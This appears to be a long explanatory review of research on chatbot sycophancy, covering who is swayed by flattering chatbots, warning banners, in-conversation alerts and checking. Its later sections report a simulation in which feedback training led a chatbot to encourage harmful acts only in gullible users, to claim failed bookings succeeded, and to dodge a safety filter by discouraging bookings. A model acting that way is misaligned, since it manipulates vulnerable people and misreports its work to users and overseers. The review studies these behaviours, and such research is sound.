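Another problem is that participants answered the personality questions after the chat, when the chatbot had already approved or disapproved of what they had done. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that flattery can change how people describe themselves. If approval also made participants feel more open-minded, their openness scores would partly reflect the chatbot they had talked to. Humility scores may be more stable, since they barely differed between the groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Measuring the trait before the chat avoids the problem.

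In The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026), Cinoo Lee, a co-author of the *Science* paper, says that some participants were "explicitly open" at the start, and the article reports that the researchers could see attitudes changing in the chat logs. Starting with an open attitude apparently doesn't guarantee that a person won't be swayed. But these examples from the logs don't show whether open participants changed more or less than the others.

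Other experiments at least recorded how firmly people held their views beforehand. Participants in the political experiments rated their attitudes and certainty before and after the chat, according to PsyPost, which mentions no humility scale. Naveed and Fain also asked people for their opinions and confidence before each policy discussion, and gave them a questionnaire about their experience with chatbots. They found that the chatbot version had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective version had greater odds of becoming less confident than those who talked to the default.

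The researchers could use these data to check whether people who began less certain moved further when a chatbot agreed or disagreed with them. That would test part of both arguments, since both depend on humble users starting from weaker beliefs. It would not test humility itself, because a person can be humble about most things and quite sure that a four-day week is a good idea. People who start near the top of a certainty scale also have little room to become more certain, which could make them look resistant to flattery when they are not.

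Most studies that combine humility with chatbots test whether the chatbot changes the trait, rather than whether the trait protects users. For example, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) examines whether a structured conversation with an AI can raise intellectual humility.

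## Does self-checking, or knowing that chatbots flatter, protect users?

When researchers warn people that a chatbot may flatter them, people think less of the chatbot but go along with it about as much as before. Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with the user. In one small experiment, alerts during the conversation also helped people resist a chatbot that was steering them. Checking an answer elsewhere probably protects users best, but studies of checking have mostly used wrong answers, which aren't the same as agreeable ones.

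Protection can involve four steps: knowing that chatbots flatter people, noticing when one does, discounting its answer (giving it less weight), and checking with another source. For example, Ruth wrongly believes that antibiotics will clear up her flu, and her chatbot replies, "Yes, antibiotics should help." She might know all about flattery and still miss it here, or notice it and believe the answer anyway. She can also skip steps, since someone who always asks a pharmacist about medicines doesn't need to notice the flattery.

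### Noticing flattery in one's own conversation

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. They had planted four errors in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and identified the student's misunderstandings in a hidden step. One chatbot then endorsed those misunderstandings, while the other corrected them.

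With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on wrong or irrelevant advice, and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71 per cent) said they had noticed no difference. The other seven had noticed one, but with so few people, the true share who notice could be about 15 to 49 per cent.

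The low number is less surprising because the researchers designed the two chatbots to behave alike whenever the student was right. The only sign of sycophancy was agreement with a mistake, and a student who could recognise the mistake would probably not have made it. Tone was little help either, since even the corrective chatbot's sample reply begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

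Some users notice that chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. Some posters had spotted stock praise, such as "Perfect" at the start of a reply. Others had tested the chatbot on things they knew about. One, who was relying on ChatGPT for a startup, suggested deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Posters also compared answers with other chatbots, search engines or books, or noticed that the chatbot changed sides when they rephrased a question. Most of these methods are forms of self-checking, so checking may lead people to notice flattery, rather than the other way round.

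This collection of posts can't show how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to it, and people who have never noticed it wouldn't post about it. Many posters were also complaining about compliments, which they found irritating rather than harmful. Compliments are easy to notice, but the startup founder could recognise that the chatbot was wrong to agree only because the founder already knew the ideas were bad.

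People may notice disagreement more readily than extra agreement. When Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots on opinion questions, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8 per cent of the time, the default version 71.7 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5 per cent. The two gaps are similar in size, but participants rated only the objective version differently from the default. Ratings measure noticing only indirectly, though, because people can notice extra agreement and not mind it.

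Failing to notice flattery doesn't always harm a user's work. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. Most adults can judge a complaint email without help, which probably protected these participants, while novices repairing a program had no comparable skill to rely on.

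"Noticing sycophancy" can also mean several things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers apply "sycophancy" to agreeing with a false claim, to excessive praise and to withholding corrective feedback. A user who is good at spotting praise might still miss withheld feedback, because it never appears on the screen.

### Do warnings make people discount the answer?

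Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether an on-screen warning helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an approving version of GPT-4o, modelled on the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

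The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Outcome | AI label only | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
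| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both flattery warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their wish to use it again. No banner significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

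The evidence that warnings don't work is stronger for willingness to repair than for feeling in the right. The strongest warning had similar effects on feeling in the right (−0.09) and perceived objectivity (−0.11), but only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the strongest warning's confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 0.20, so by their rule the result is inconclusive. Combining the two flattery warnings, and assuming groups of equal size, gives a drop of about 0.085 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.08). For willingness to repair, the strongest warning's interval rules out any improvement above 0.09. Warnings may therefore make people feel slightly less in the right, but there is no sign that the strongest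 one makes them readier to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding about political discussions. Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused.

Just knowing that the source is an AI seems to help even less. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but it did not change how much the messages persuaded them.

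People might trust a chatbot less and still follow it for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners significantly reduced that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways users in general but doubt that it sways them. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010) as evidence that flattery from other people influences behaviour even when the person being flattered knows it is insincere.

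The chatbot's arguments may also matter, because a user who reads that a chatbot might be biased can still find its reasons convincing, and she can't learn from the banner which reasons it left out. If Ruth's chatbot gives her three good reasons why she was right to walk out of a quarrel with her sister, she may decide that it is flattering her and still remember the reasons. A warning would then need to make her look for her sister's side of the story, which these banners didn't suggest.

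It is hard to tell from people's choices alone whether they discount a chatbot's agreement when they haven't been warned about it. Conlon and Schwardmann considered whether people might be immune to sycophancy. Their default chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration when it favoured the user's leaning, and their more sycophantic chatbot was 58.7 points more likely. The additional one-sidedness clearly made a difference, because it cancelled the default chatbot's moderating effect. But the more sycophantic chatbot also gave fewer counter-arguments, so even users who ignored every supporting argument would have chosen much as they did without a chatbot, which is what happened. Users' greater certainty is better evidence that they didn't ignore the agreement completely.

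Users also have to adjust how much they discount a chatbot's replies according to what that particular chatbot does. The suspicious user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations was fairly well protected because she revised her trust after every reply. A fixed banner shows the same advice whether the chatbot has given a useful correction or empty agreement.

### Resisting an opponent and resisting an ally

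Warnings can help protect people from a chatbot instructed to change their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked with a chatbot instructed to shift those views, and then gave their views again. In one experiment they discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side of an issue.

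Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). The reduction was about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, because the chatbots didn't change people's attitudes very much. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

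These chatbots argued against the participant's starting position, unless it was near the middle of the scale, in which case the direction was random. Most participants could therefore resist by keeping the opinion they already held, whereas users resisting a flattering chatbot have to give up the welcome conclusion that they were right. People may take a warning more seriously when it gives them a reason to do what they already want to do.

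Users may also fail to notice persuasion when a chatbot agrees with them. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. Ruth would probably recognise it in a chatbot that argued against her politics, but she might miss it in one that told her she was right. Frantzi and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot persuaded people more when it shared their values, and sometimes shifted their views away from its position when it didn't. But they also cite a study in which people were more vulnerable to deceptive rhetoric when it contradicted their beliefs, so people don't always resist opponents better.

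Differences in measurement could explain some of the contrast. Orchinik and Rand recorded attitudes before and after the chat, which makes small effects easier to detect, whereas participants in the banner experiment reported only afterwards how right they felt. If the political ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a 2-point reduction would be 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as the flattery warnings' uncertain effect on how right people felt.

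The 48 per cent figure also depends on knowing how far people moved without a warning. We can't calculate a matching percentage for the banners, because nobody measured how right those people would have felt without the chatbot. A drop of 0.085 standard deviations would cancel half of the approving chatbot's influence if the chatbot had raised that feeling by 0.17, but only a seventh if it had raised it by 0.6.

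Marvel and Ju found that warnings about sycophancy didn't reduce overconfidence in political discussions either, so the subject matter is less likely to explain the difference. People may therefore find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that argues against them. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same warning and randomly assigning them to a chatbot that argues for or against their view.

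### Alerts during the conversation

A general warning leaves users to work out for themselves which replies to distrust. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors a conversation and uses an animated dog to alert the user when it detects a manipulative pattern. It checks for five patterns: sycophancy, favouring a brand, implying human feelings or experiences, slipping in changes that the user didn't ask for, and giving harmful advice.

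The researchers had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use these patterns. People followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time without alerts, and 53.7 per cent of the time when an alert appeared as soon as a pattern was detected. When the alert also required a written response, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other two. Briefing people on the patterns beforehand didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations.

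The alerts worked without making people more likely to report manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and those who received the effective alerts didn't report significantly more awareness afterwards. Users may therefore discount an answer without being able to say what was wrong with it. But flagging takes effort, so some people may have noticed manipulation without reporting it.

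Participants flagged only 4.0 per cent of the sycophantic replies, yet followed the recommendations that came with sycophancy 77.0 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any pattern. A sycophantic reply supports what the user already wants to do, and many people would have done it anyway, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that flattery was the most persuasive pattern. The experiment can't show how many would have acted the same way without the flattery, because every group talked to a manipulative chatbot.

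For the same reason, the study can't show whether the alerts would also put people off good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite other research in which faulty monitoring steered people away from accurate information, and note that people get used to repeated warnings. Each group also had only about 30 people, so the drop of 18 percentage points needs replication.

In the same study, people who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more manipulative replies (r = 0.19) but were not significantly less likely to follow the recommendations. People who trusted AI more followed more of the recommendations (r = 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (r = −0.33). A correlation of 0.22 means that trust accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations.

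These analyses were exploratory and covered all five patterns together, so they are weak evidence about sycophancy in particular. The researchers also measured the traits after the task, so a pleasant conversation could have raised both people's trust and their willingness to follow the advice. Still, the results suggest that being good at spotting falsehoods may not be enough to protect users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a similar finding from a shopping experiment, in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

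### Checking the answer elsewhere

Checking can protect a user who hasn't noticed a problem, but people often skip it when it takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), as summarised by *AI Watchdog*, reports five studies with 731 people. An AI's explanations made people less likely to accept its wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Participants had also practised with the AI beforehand and learned immediately whether their answers were right, which chatbot users rarely do.

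The same person may therefore check some answers and not others. Ruth can ask a pharmacist about antibiotics in two minutes. Checking whether she was right to walk out of a quarrel with her sister would mean hearing her sister's account, which takes longer and is less pleasant. A questionnaire that measures how much she enjoys thinking can't capture that difference.

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own judgement first. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that this approach, called cognitive forcing, has reduced reliance on AI in single decisions more dependably than explanations have. But they also cite a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in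 need for cognition, who enjoy thinking less. This suggests that cognitive forcing may do least for the people who are least inclined to check. It could even backfire with a sycophantic chatbot, because a user who types in her own judgement first has told the chatbot what to agree with.

People also become less willing to admit that they don't know something when an AI offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. The paper connects the effect to "cognitive surrender" (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which roughly means letting the AI's answer replace one's own thinking. It proposes three possible causes: people may trust the AI, they may feel that committing to an answer is less risky once one is available, or the fluent wording may suppress the doubt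 that would otherwise make them pause.

The role of users' traits depends on the cause. If the cause is trust, people who trust AI most should surrender most, which would fit the weak correlation in *AI Watchdog*. If it is fluent wording, a sceptical user could be just as vulnerable on a subject where nothing in the answer seems odd to her.

Using AI may also weaken the habit of checking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes that trust leads students to use AI routinely, and routine use weakens their need to understand the material. If so, heavy users would come to check less even if they started out careful. But a one-time survey would show the same pattern if students who disliked checking chose to use AI more, so testing the proposal would require following the same students over time.

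People who are good at catching a chatbot's errors when it contradicts them might be much worse at catching errors that match their beliefs. Suppose a user believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a chatbot tells her it is Sydney. The contradiction gives her a reason to check. If she already believes it is Sydney and the chatbot agrees, nothing prompts her to look it up. The harm differs too, since the first error could replace a true belief, while the second leaves a false one in place and perhaps makes her surer of it.

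The experiment with novice programmers comes closest to combining the two, because its sycophantic chatbot was both agreeable and wrong. But it didn't test whether students more inclined to check did better, and with 24 people it could hardly have done so. A finding that reflective people resist wrong quiz answers would therefore be a reason to expect that they resist flattery too, but not yet evidence that they do.

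A check also has to be independent of what the user hopes to hear. One of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' collection recommends consulting at least three independent sources. Three chatbots that all receive the message "I think antibiotics will clear up my flu" may not be independent in this sense, because each could agree with the same stated opinion. Ruth would probably learn more by asking the pharmacist, or by asking a second chatbot what treats flu without mentioning antibiotics.

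## Are credulous or trusting users affected more, and can training single them out?

People who like AI may follow a chatbot's judgement more than others do, both when it takes their side and when it criticises them. The evidence is limited and concerns attitudes to AI rather than credulity. In simulations, researchers have trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour in gullible users and gave everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2 per cent of the users were gullible.

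### People who like AI

In their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues checked whether a chatbot's approval affected some people more than others. They looked at age, gender, ethnicity, the Big Five personality traits, knowledge and use of AI, and general attitude to AI. For each trait, they estimated an interaction: how much the effect of an approving reply changes when the trait rises by one point.

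Attitude to AI stood out in the first experiment with imaginary disputes. Approval made people feel more in the right by about 2 points on average, and this effect grew by 0.31 for each additional point on the attitude scale. If the relationship is linear, approval would move someone two points above the average attitude by about 2.6 points, and a sceptic two points below it by about 1.4, which is still a lot.

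About one in 20 tests comes out significant even when there is no real effect, and the reported figures imply that Cheng and colleagues ran 22 tests for each outcome. To account for this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The corrected value, q, was 0.002 for the interaction between approval and attitude to AI when the outcome was feeling in the right. No other interaction between approval and a trait had a q below 0.05.

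One of the 22 tests just missed the 0.05 threshold. In that test, approval also reduced willingness to repair the relationship more among people who liked AI, and the reduction grew by 0.21 points for each additional point of attitude toward AI. The p-value was 0.0046, the second smallest of the 22, so q was 0.0046 × 22 ÷ 2, or about 0.051.

In the live chat about real conflicts, attitude to AI didn't significantly change the effect on feeling in the right (p = 0.08, q = 0.83). Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that the first result generalises to people with a personal stake. The result for repair looks more consistent. It was 0.20 in the live chat, almost the same as with imaginary disputes, but again it wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.015, q = 0.31). Pooling the two estimates gives 0.20 with a p-value of about 0.0002. This is stronger evidence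 than either experiment provides alone, but the two results were chosen afterwards because they looked promising, so a new experiment would have to confirm the finding.

People who like AI seem to be swayed by a chatbot's criticism as well as its approval, rather than being especially susceptible to flattery. With imaginary disputes, attitude to AI had almost no overall relation to feeling in the right, so the interaction implies that each additional point of attitude went with feeling about 0.18 points more in the right after approval and about 0.13 points less after disapproval. In the live chat, similar arithmetic suggests that people who liked AI were readier to make amends after criticism (by about 0.26 points for each point of attitude), while their attitude made little difference after approval (0.06). If so, this tendency to go along with the chatbot would help them whenever it is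 right.

The measure of attitudes to AI has the same weakness as the personality scores, because participants reported their attitudes only after the chatbot had given its verdict. Their opinion of AI may have fallen if they rejected the chatbot's criticism or risen if they felt vindicated. That would produce the same pattern even if attitudes to AI had no effect on how easily people were swayed.

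The same difficulty applies to a result from the second experiment with imaginary disputes. Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective, with interactions of 0.72 on feeling in the right and −0.52 on willingness to repair. People may find approval more convincing when they think the adviser is objective. But they could only judge the adviser after reading its reply, and those who found the reply convincing may have called the adviser objective for that reason.

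### Can almost anyone be susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues wrote in their preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible, then softened this to "almost anyone" in *Science*. The claim is reasonable if it means that ordinary people can be swayed, but it doesn't imply that everyone is equally easy to sway.

The live-chat experiment could have detected only fairly large differences between people. If a trait split the 800 participants in half, the effect on how right participants felt would have to differ between the halves by about 0.45 points to be statistically significant, judging by the published margin of error, even without correcting for multiple tests. If approval shifted that feeling by 1.2 points in the more credulous half and 0.85 points in the less credulous half, the experiment would miss the difference about two times in three.

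It also had no credulity scale. The closest trait it measured was agreeableness, which partly reflects how trusting people are. In both the live chat and the first experiment with imaginary disputes, agreeableness didn't significantly change how much approval affected people's feeling of being in the right or their willingness to repair, even before correction for multiple comparisons. This counts slightly against the idea that trusting people are much easier to flatter, but the personality questionnaire was very short, and trusting other people isn't the same as believing a chatbot.

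### People who use AI often

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 30 decisions, the default chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning on average, and the shift was larger among those who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users (p = 0.02). This is the opposite of what we should see if heavy users were the easiest to flatter, because a sycophantic chatbot would then push them furthest towards what they already wanted to do.

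This fits with the results on attitudes to AI if people who like or use AI give its answers more weight. That would make the approving reply move people further towards their own side and the default chatbot move them further away from it. Weekly users also found the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did, as we would expect if they took the contents more seriously.

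Experience might also teach people how to use a chatbot, for example by ignoring its compliments and looking for the facts. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imaginary disputes provides weak evidence of this. Approval caused a smaller drop in willingness to repair among people who used AI more (an interaction of 0.29, p = 0.02), the opposite of the result for people who liked AI. The interaction was not significant after the correction (q = 0.16). If it is real, enthusiasm for AI and experience with it have opposite effects, so a study that used one as a proxy for the other could reach the wrong conclusion.

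Awareness of flattery doesn't obviously explain the result for frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people about the downsides of AI tools, and the effect on those who mentioned sycophancy or flattery didn't differ significantly from the effect on those who didn't mention it.

Confusion about the task may matter more than credulity or trust. Participants answered two comprehension questions about the task before each decision. The default chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.36 standard deviations on decisions where they had made a mistake on those questions, and by 0.19 where they hadn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but we would expect a difference in this direction if the chatbot helped mainly by supplying missing information. In that case, people who readily accept explanations would benefit, provided that the explanations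 are good.

The researchers randomised the chatbot but not how often people used AI. Weekly users could differ from others in education, age or the kinds of mistakes they make, and people misled by chatbots may have stopped using them. The result therefore describes people who currently use AI often, and doesn't show that using AI more would make anyone harder to flatter.

### How far can trust stand in for credulity?

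None of these is a measure of credulity. Trust in AI comes closest, but it may be warranted. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ruth accepts every answer, including the 20 wrong ones. Daniel accepts 76 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both accept most of what they read and might rate their trust at 6 out of 7, so a trust rating wouldn't distinguish them. A test that mixes right and wrong answers would show that Ruth accepts more of the wrong ones.

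There is some evidence that people who trust AI more also follow it more, such as the weak correlation in the study of alerts. But if trust caused the influence, reducing trust should make people harder to sway, and it hasn't done so reliably. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. The AI group trusted it much less, scoring it 1.09 points lower on moral trust and 0.56 points lower on capability and reliability, but an approving reply still changed their judgement of the dispute about as much. The banners that warned of flattery also reduced trust without clearly reducing the chatbot's influence.

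Something else may therefore explain the correlation between trust and influence. One possibility is credulity, since a credulous person would probably both trust the chatbot and believe it. Another is that people rate a chatbot as trustworthy because they have already found its arguments convincing. Either way, the correlation is weak evidence about credulity, and a campaign to make people trust AI less might not protect credulous people at all.

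### Training a chatbot on gullible users

The experiments so far hold the chatbot fixed and measure which users are easier to sway. Training a chatbot on users' reactions could also lead it to treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how this could happen, using simulated users.

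The procedure begins with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing thousands of situations in which a user might turn to a chatbot. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, then replies. Another language model plays the user and rates the reply, and the best- and worst-rated conversations count as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The developer trains the chatbot to produce more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones. The new version then talks to more simulated users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

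For the fourth step, Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ordinary approval training compares two replies to the same message, but users normally see one reply and press one button. KTO can train a model on those separate clicks, which a company can collect for free.

They tried four settings, with about 128,000 starting situations in all.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
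|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

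In the first runs, every simulated user could be led to reward bad behaviour. Users of the booking service couldn't see that the tool had failed, so they gave a thumbs-up to a false "your flight is booked" and a thumbs-down to an honest report of the error. The chatbot began with almost no harmful behaviour outside the advice setting, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

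Every customer could realistically miss a hidden error, but not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They had Claude describe some users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent and making their own decisions. They also set the ratings so that the first group rated replies highly when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, while the independent users didn't.

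The researchers then made the gullible group smaller and smaller. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The trained chatbot gave different advice when two stories differed only in the user's character. It still targeted the vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't say that they were gullible, so it must have used other cues.

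Ordinary approval training averages everyone's ratings, which could hide what such a small group wants. But if the conversation reveals who is asking, the chatbot can earn a thumbs-up from both that group and everyone else by answering them differently. This is a particular danger of training on users, because they describe their lives to the chatbot, and one with a memory can use those details in later conversations. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves when they compare two replies to a stranger's question.

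### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues found that mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training hardly reduced the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They added two public safety datasets at every round, and in some runs these made up 75 per cent of the training data. The chatbot's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

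Their second remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter it out of the training data if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, with a list of principles, and with a harm score from 1 to 5, removing everything that scored above 2. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best.

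In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to catch than a false confirmation. It is also harder for users to notice, because they may stay home and never know that the tool failed, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they turned up without a ticket.

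In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

Standard tests were poor at finding the problem. Even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gullible, the chatbot's scores did not change. Those tests contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest checking the chatbot's replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, which developers can do but outside testers usually can't.

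They also had a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 per cent were gullible write out its reasoning before each reply. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to manipulate the user for their supposed benefit. Reading it could therefore expose some of this behaviour, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

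### From simulated to real users

Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results. However, they tested the 2 per cent case only in therapy conversations, each of which consisted of a single reply, so simulated users had no time to take the bad advice, regret it and change their rating.

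The researchers also wrote the simulation's gullible users to reward harm, so the results can't show how many real people would. Cheng and colleagues found no significant trait differences in how much participants liked approval, but they could still have missed a small group with very different tastes, because 2 per cent of the 800 people in the live chat is only 16, or about eight for each chatbot.

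Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real ones. People may enjoy validation, rate a reply before its consequences are clear, or fail to see what the chatbot did. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found with human raters that training for approval can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. That study had lower stakes and didn't test whether a model can pick out vulnerable users.

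Some differences from the simulation make targeting less likely in practice. Real users click thumbs-up for many reasons, and chatbots aren't given a paragraph describing each user's character, so the signal would be weaker. Companies also reward things other than approval, as OpenAI did even in the GPT-4o update that went wrong. But today's models are far more capable than Llama-3-8B and would probably be better at inferring what kind of person is writing. The simulation shows that training on user feedback can produce a chatbot that targets vulnerable people, but not that any deployed chatbot does so.

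### How an average can hide a vulnerable minority

A company could favour a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable minority just by choosing whichever of two finished versions more users return to, even if it never trained on anyone's clicks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable to flattery. If the chatbot is honest, 40 per cent of all users return the next day. If it flatters them, 80 per cent of the vulnerable users return, but only 39.5 per cent of the rest do, because they find it slightly annoying. The company gives each version to 500,000 people.

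| Group | Users | Return to the honest version | Return to the flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Everyone else | 490,000 | 196,000 (40%) | 193,550 (39.5%) |
| Total | 500,000 | 200,000 (40%) | 201,550 (40.3%) |

The flattering version wins, although 98 per cent of users come back to it less often. The company would see only the bottom row, where the change looks like a small general improvement. A test of this size would usually detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points. A large company could run one, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to the figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite.

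The outcome depends on how much the other users mind. If their return rate fell below about 39.2 per cent, the honest version would win. Breaking the results down by age or country might not reveal the problem, because vulnerable users could be spread across all those groups. The company would need a measure of vulnerability taken before the test.

A chatbot that could recognise the vulnerable users, as in the simulation, would get even more users to return. It could flatter only them, so 80 per cent of vulnerable users and 40 per cent of the others would return, or 40.8 per cent overall. The other 98 per cent would then have no flattery to complain about, so the company would lose the one signal in its figures that counted against flattery.

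## How do a user and a chatbot reinforce each other in a long conversation?

A user's messages change a chatbot's answers, which can change what the user writes next. Experiments support the first half of this loop. Chatbots give more agreeable answers when the user states a belief, and training them to be warm leads them to make more mistakes, especially when the user sounds sad. The evidence for the whole loop is weaker and comes mainly from the chat logs of 19 people who showed delusional thinking while using a chatbot. In a statistical model of those logs, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones.

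### How wording changes the answer

In ordinary chats, people who phrase things differently usually also ask about different things, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of phrasing on a chatbot's reply. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Ask Don't Tell* by writing 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects and having a language model reword each one in ten ways. For example, a question about whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta became a plain statement, a belief ("I believe") and a conviction ("I am convinced"). Some versions attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I", and half of the ten denied the claim.

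GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompt versions, and two language models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the whole scale. Among those versions, convictions got the most sycophantic answers and plain statements got the least. Versions worded with "I" also got more sycophantic answers than those worded with "the user".

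Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. However, it rose much more between a plain statement and a belief than between a belief and a conviction (0.86 against 0.10 on their model's scale). "Al dente is better" sounds at least as certain as "I believe al dente is better", so sycophancy may depend more on whether the claim is presented as someone's view than on how certain it sounds. The scoring may also explain part of the gap between questions and statements, since a bare question contains no opinion to agree with.

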